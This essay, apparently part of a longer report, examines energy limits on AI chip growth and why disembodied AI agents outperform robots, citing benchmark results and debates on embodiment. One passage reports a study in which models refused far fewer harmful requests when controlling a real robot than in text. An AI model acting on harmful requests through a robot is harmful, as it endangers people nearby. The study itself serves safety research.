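Davidson and colleagues estimate how much chip production could grow before energy supply limited it. AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, and the team thinks this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, which the team counts as about five orders of magnitude. Collecting the Sun's whole output would add roughly nine more.

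A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings, and a further factor of a billion is about 30 more. If chip production doubled every year, it would reach the limit on Earth in 18 years and the limit for the Sun in 48. If it doubled every month, it would reach the Sun's limit in four years, though flights between planets take months and would make that pace very hard to sustain. More efficient chips would yield more computing from the same energy.

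The 3,000-fold figure is generous. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so 3,000 times as much is 6 × 10¹⁶ watts. Panels that turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity would deliver less than half of that even if they covered the whole planet, oceans included. Davidson and colleagues' total still holds after this correction because they round it down to five orders of magnitude.

Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, could power 10¹⁴ robots at 100 watts each, and expects energy to run short before raw materials. Humanoid robots would run out of room sooner, because that many would have only about 1.5 square metres of land each. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh as much as three thousand years of steel production at the present rate.

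Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, although dark panels absorb more of it than pale sand. Fusion reactors, or collectors in space that beam power down, would add new heat. An extra 10¹⁶ watts would equal about 8 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so this would raise its radiating temperature of 255 kelvin by about 2 per cent, or 5 °C, before any change in ice or clouds. Industry could avoid this warming by moving into space, where it would need large radiators.

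Machines that spread beyond a single star cannot keep doubling in number at a fixed rate forever. They cannot travel faster than light, so the volume they can reach grows at most as the cube of time, and steady doubling eventually requires more matter and energy than that volume contains.

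## What a system without a body avoids, and what it still cannot do

A new copy of a purely digital system needs no motors, mines or delivery lorries if the computers to run it already exist. It never waits for an arm to swing or a battery to charge. In 2026 it can also learn and check its work more easily than a robot can. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on their own. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes their progress to four conditions, all of which are weaker for robots: the work comes in the form the model already uses, a computer can check the results, data is plentiful, and anyone can copy or reset the working environment.

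### Why software suits a language model

A coding agent reads files and error messages as text, and its actions are also text. A robot has to work out the state of a kitchen from partial, noisy images, and its commands take effect only through motors, gears and friction. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *When the World Is the Test Suite* with an agent that writes a program to put a moka pot on a stove. The gripper follows the program, which aims at the centre of the pot's outline, but it closes on empty air beside the handle and the pot stays where it was.

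Software often comes with tests that run quickly and give the same result every time. A robot has no similar test for whether a pot is stable on the burner, so someone has to define success, and a person or a program has to judge whether it was achieved. According to Li and colleagues, the best of 13 vision-language judges on a test called FailBench had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly, and guessing would give 0.5. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on both, and a robot succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts. The judge would then approve about 15 successes and 18 failures, so a robot trained to copy the approved attempts would copy more failures than successes.

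A finished system also performs worse when it can't reliably check whether it has succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes two systems that attempted ten tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated test for robot arms. When their tools stopped showing whether an attempt had succeeded, their average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1.

Data is also much scarcer for robots. OpenAI trained Codex, an early coding model, on 54 million public code repositories, whereas DROID, a dataset of robot-arm recordings, contains only 350 hours.

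Copying and resetting a software environment takes almost no computing. Robots can get a similar benefit from a simulator where its physics is accurate, but simulation takes far more computing. Li and colleagues cite Eurekaverse, in which a language model designs terrain for training legged robots. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees. It also uses eight graphics chips for about 24 hours, because the only way to judge a terrain is to train simulated robots on it.

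Most software also waits while an agent thinks, and version control lets the agent undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of a program. A robot's surroundings keep moving while it decides, which can lead to collisions, and it cannot undo damage such as a broken cup. The robot therefore has to recognise danger before it acts, but current models do this less reliably when controlling a robot than in conversation. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which six leading models refused 72 per cent of harmful requests in text but only 18 per cent in trials with a real robot.

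### What a reset is worth

*Embodied First Exam* (2026) connects coding agents to 47 kinds of simulated robot and varies what the agent can see and do. Li and colleagues report results for GPT-6 Astra on 391 of its harder tasks:

| What Astra could use | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets to saved moments | 53% |
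| Sensors, exact states and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

The tasks stayed the same, so the rise from 28 to 77 per cent comes from better information and the chance to try again. When resets were allowed, 66 per cent of the successes came on an attempt that began from a saved moment, which let Astra repeat a difficult stage without redoing the whole task.

A physical robot cannot return to a saved state. Engineers can build machinery that puts objects back in place, but Li and colleagues warn that a convenient reset may never recreate the awkward positions where testing a program matters most.

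### One model's scores with and without a body

Astra does far better at mathematics than at controlling robots.

| Test | What it contains | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulated tasks within a robot arm's reach | 74.8% |
| RobotWorld | 84 simulated tasks for arms, legged robots, vehicles and drones | 19.0% |

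OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the mathematics score to 98 per cent. The RoboLab score comes from a long session in which Astra could work on the task as a coding agent. When Astra only answered each request with a movement, it scored 66.3 per cent. Both RoboLab scores beat the 51.0 per cent achieved by the best trained movement policy on the test's public ranking.

In *RobotWorld*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Astra and four other models one attempt at each of 84 tasks. Astra completed 16, including inserting a charger, closing a drawer and stacking blocks in order. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13, and no other model completed more than two. Together, the five models completed 21 different tasks.

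Nobody has matched these tests for difficulty, so the 79-point gap between the mathematics and RobotWorld scores does not measure how much having a body lowers performance. The higher score in mathematics is still striking, because few people can solve research-level mathematics problems, while almost anyone can close a drawer.

### Why the gap is not a physical limit

The simulated physics in RobotWorld paused while the models were computing, so slow computation cannot explain Astra's 68 failures. Yang and colleagues found other causes in the recordings. In some, the robot reached the position the model had specified but lost the object on the way. In others, the model kept repeating a movement that had no effect, or stopped because it mistook an unfinished task for a complete one. These are mistakes of perception and judgement, and a better model with the same robot could avoid them.

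Another model avoided some of Astra's failures. Opus 5.5 completed three of the four drone tasks, while Astra completed one, and it kept a four-legged robot standing after a push, which Astra could not do. Five of the tasks Astra failed were possible with the same robot and the same commands. The 63 tasks that every model failed are harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues have not shown that each one can be solved within the rules. A few might be impossible for any mind that uses those controls.

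Results for the same model also vary widely with how people connect it to the robot. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that published scores for Astra on RoboDojo run from 22 to 85 per cent. The lowest score comes from a study in which Astra sent movement commands directly. In the highest-scoring study, researchers gave it a small set of general tools and about a page of guidance for each task. The studies also used different test layouts and rules, so the tools do not explain the whole difference.

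*Embodied First Exam* offers a cleaner comparison on 456 tasks. Astra solved 34 per cent of them through OpenAI's coding program Codex and 22 per cent through Anthropic's Claude Code. *JustRUA* (2026) cites a study of Claude models that also found that the way a model is connected strongly affects its results.

Extra tools can lower the success rate of a model that already does better without them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes another test in which restricting the models to ready-made skills such as grasping lowered Astra's success rate from 92 to 61 per cent, though it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 11 to 63 per cent.

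As with Physical Intelligence's household robot, the hardware in other tests could do more than its software achieved. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), people controlling a robot hand remotely moved objects within the hand with what the paper describes as human-level skill. In the same study, a network trained on 50 recordings of people installing a light bulb succeeded in 7 of 15 attempts, and its main difficulty was lining up the bulb. *SAPS* (2026) combined a person's steering with a trained model's movements, which succeeded more often than the model alone, both in simulation and on a real robot.

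Training for a particular task can supply some of the missing skill. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that Astra navigated better than the systems it was compared with, but was worse at moving objects within a robot's hand than networks trained by reinforcement learning for that task alone.

A physical limit would appear in such tests as a task that no controller could finish in the time allowed. A perfect score would not show that the limits were gone, because a robot that completed all 84 tasks in RobotWorld might still take as long as a person on each one.

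### A similar gap without any robot

Models also fall behind when they operate ordinary computer programs through a screen, even though this involves no physical work. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, compares different kinds of work using a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes in visual computer use.

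The paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, attributes 75 per cent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR suggests that poor tools of this kind could explain much of the gap, though perhaps not on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text. Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, but were about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64, which fits the range that METR found.

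These estimates use results up to early 2025 and are noisy. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* puts the median human time for the original OSWorld tasks at about 112 seconds. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces short tasks with complete professional workflows, which take humans a median of about 1.6 hours according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), roughly 50 times longer. The move to longer tests suggests that models have improved a lot since METR's study, but it does not show how large the gap is now.

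METR's study included one physical activity, driving with Tesla's software, where progress was much slower, doubling about every 20 months. Physical limits may not be the reason, since developers of driving software also have to collect data on rare road events and meet much stricter reliability standards.

### How much faster thinking could save

The table applies Amdahl's law to five activities. The times and shares are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The largest gain assumes infinitely fast thinking.

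| Activity | Assumed total time | Assumed fixed time | Fixed share | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 1,000 hours | 1 hour of running a proof checker | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| Writing software | 1,000 hours | 50 hours of running tests and waiting for users | 5% | 20 times |
| Repairing a sink | 2 hours | 1.6 hours of travelling, dismantling and fitting | 80% | 1.25 times |
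| Running a warehouse, for each order | 10 hours | 9 hours of moving goods and waiting for lorries | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Building a factory | 24 months | 18 months of construction and installation | 75% | 1.3 times |

The figures for digital work depend heavily on small assumptions. If the proof checker ran for ten hours instead of one, the largest gain would fall from 1,000 to about 100. The figures for physical work are much less sensitive. Reducing the fixed share of the sink repair from 80 to 70 per cent raises the gain only from 1.25 to 1.4.

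Better decisions could also reduce the fixed time, as in the drug programme. For example, a plumber who brings the right washer avoids a second journey.

The fixed time depends on the task, not on the kind of system that does it. An embodied general intelligence with enough computing power could prove the theorem as quickly as a purely digital one. Some software also involves long physical waits. A program that controls a lift needs trials with a lift, and one that predicts harvests has to wait for a harvest.

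### Working through other people and machines

A digital system can get a sink repaired by hiring a plumber. It might diagnose the leak from a video in a second and send exact instructions, but the plumber still has to travel, take the pipe apart and fit the new part. According to the table, this takes 1.6 hours. If the plumber isn't free until the next day, the repair will take longer than it would with a robot already in the house.

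A system that hires a plumber then has to find out whether the repair worked. It can ask the plumber or look through a camera, but either may miss a slow leak inside the wall. Hiring someone therefore brings back both the delay and the difficulty of checking physical results.

Working through people also has large advantages. Billions of people already have capable hands, a good sense of touch and experience with ordinary objects, so a digital system that can pay or persuade them does not have to wait for factories to build robots. A person who notices a wet floor can also change the plan without consulting the system.

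Remote machines remove the wait for a free worker, but they still take time to move, and the processes they control have delays of their own. For example, the automated laboratory that tested GPT-5's mixtures needed nearly three weeks for each round at one stage.

Li and colleagues describe SlowLab, a test in which such an experiment has no reset. An agent has one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments to find a good climate setting, and the evaluator scores that setting in weather the agent has not seen. Three low-cost language-model agents, tested at 48 sites, ended up close to growers' standard setting. A statistical search method that started from the standard setting did better. The slow seasons limited how much the agents could learn. They also learned less than the seasons allowed because they planted everything in two batches and so could not use measurements taken during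 a season to change what they planted.

### One mind with many bodies

If one robot needs two hours to repair a sink, a thousand robots under common control could repair a thousand sinks in the same two hours. Each household would still wait two hours for its repair, because a second robot under the same sink would mostly get in the way.

Faster thinking does let one mind direct more robots. Suppose a robot needs one second of human-speed thought for every ten seconds of movement. A mind at human speed could direct ten such robots in turn, and one that thought 10,000 times faster could direct 100,000, though each movement would still take ten seconds. Present models are too slow to direct several robots this way. Astra took 7.7 seconds over each move in the simulated city, so a single copy could direct only one robot that needed a decision every ten seconds. An operator who wanted a hundred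 robots would run a hundred copies.

Directing several bodies on one task is harder than running them separately. In *HATS* (2026), a single agent controlled four robot arms. It managed simple tasks by itself but failed at packing and pouring. One person working with the agent succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at a lifting task, about as often as two expert operators working together.

Many bodies can also share what each learns. Li and colleagues describe ASPIRE, a system that records how its robot programs fail, tests repairs and stores the successful ones in a library that agents can use for later tasks. On one simulated test, the recording system and the library together raised average success from 14 to 62 per cent. If one robot discovers that a certain kind of tap sticks, every other robot can know it minutes later, although the first robot still had to take the time to find out.

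### Does intelligence need a body?

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that intelligence depends on having a body, and they give three reasons. First, planning has to account for physical constraints, such as whether a route has enough headroom and a floor that will hold. Second, language gives only a partial interpretation of the world. Explanations of when a banana is ripe, for example, ultimately rest on people having eaten bananas of that colour. Third, there is no agreed test of general intelligence, so the most convincing demonstration would be a robot that coped with the uncontrolled real world for a long time.

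Tan and Jaiswal argue against defining general intelligence as only abstract learning and reasoning, with movement left to robotics. They say that one could exclude vision and language in the same way, and that early AI research made too little progress because such abstractions left out the hard parts.

The reply is reasonable as a point about definitions, but the other arguments support a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from them. A planner needs to know the height of a doorway, but it can read that from a drawing. The banana example shows that somebody must have eaten bananas, but a digital system can learn from what those people wrote. The last step concerns what would convince observers, and a system might have an ability before it had convinced anyone. The definition of embodiment behind these arguments also includes interaction with a virtual environment, so a simulated body could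 be enough.

*What General Intelligence Requires* treats grounding, the connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, as one of 23 separate requirements. It argues that progress on one requirement does not satisfy the others, and it opposes the view that larger models and more data will be enough by themselves. The paper also acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and all have bodies, so it is hard to tell from studying people what intelligence requires and what humans just happen to have.

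*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* accepts that intelligence needs grounding but denies that the grounding has to come from a body. Astra's success at robot tasks it had not practised gives this view some support. Its lowest score on RoboDojo, 22 per cent, was higher than the scores of all 40 trained policies that were public at the time, although Astra, unlike the policies, was given a written recipe for each task.

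The reset experiment with Astra gives some support to the other side. Li and colleagues separately analysed 91 failures at stages that needed precision. Resets solved 36 per cent of these, while telling Astra the exact state of every object solved 21 per cent, hardly more than the 19 per cent solved by a simple rerun that hid the success signal. For this delicate work, trying several times helped more than a perfect description of the scene. But Astra made those attempts in a simulator, so the result shows the value of practice rather than of a physical body.

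Touch is probably where a body adds most, because weight, friction and contact force are largely invisible to a camera. But a machine can record touch and share the recording. In simulated tasks that *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites, a leading model could interpret images from touch sensors. If general intelligence does need physical experience, at least one body has to spend time gathering it. A model trained on that experience keeps what it learned when copied to a computer without a body, but the copy cannot check for itself whether the world has since changed.
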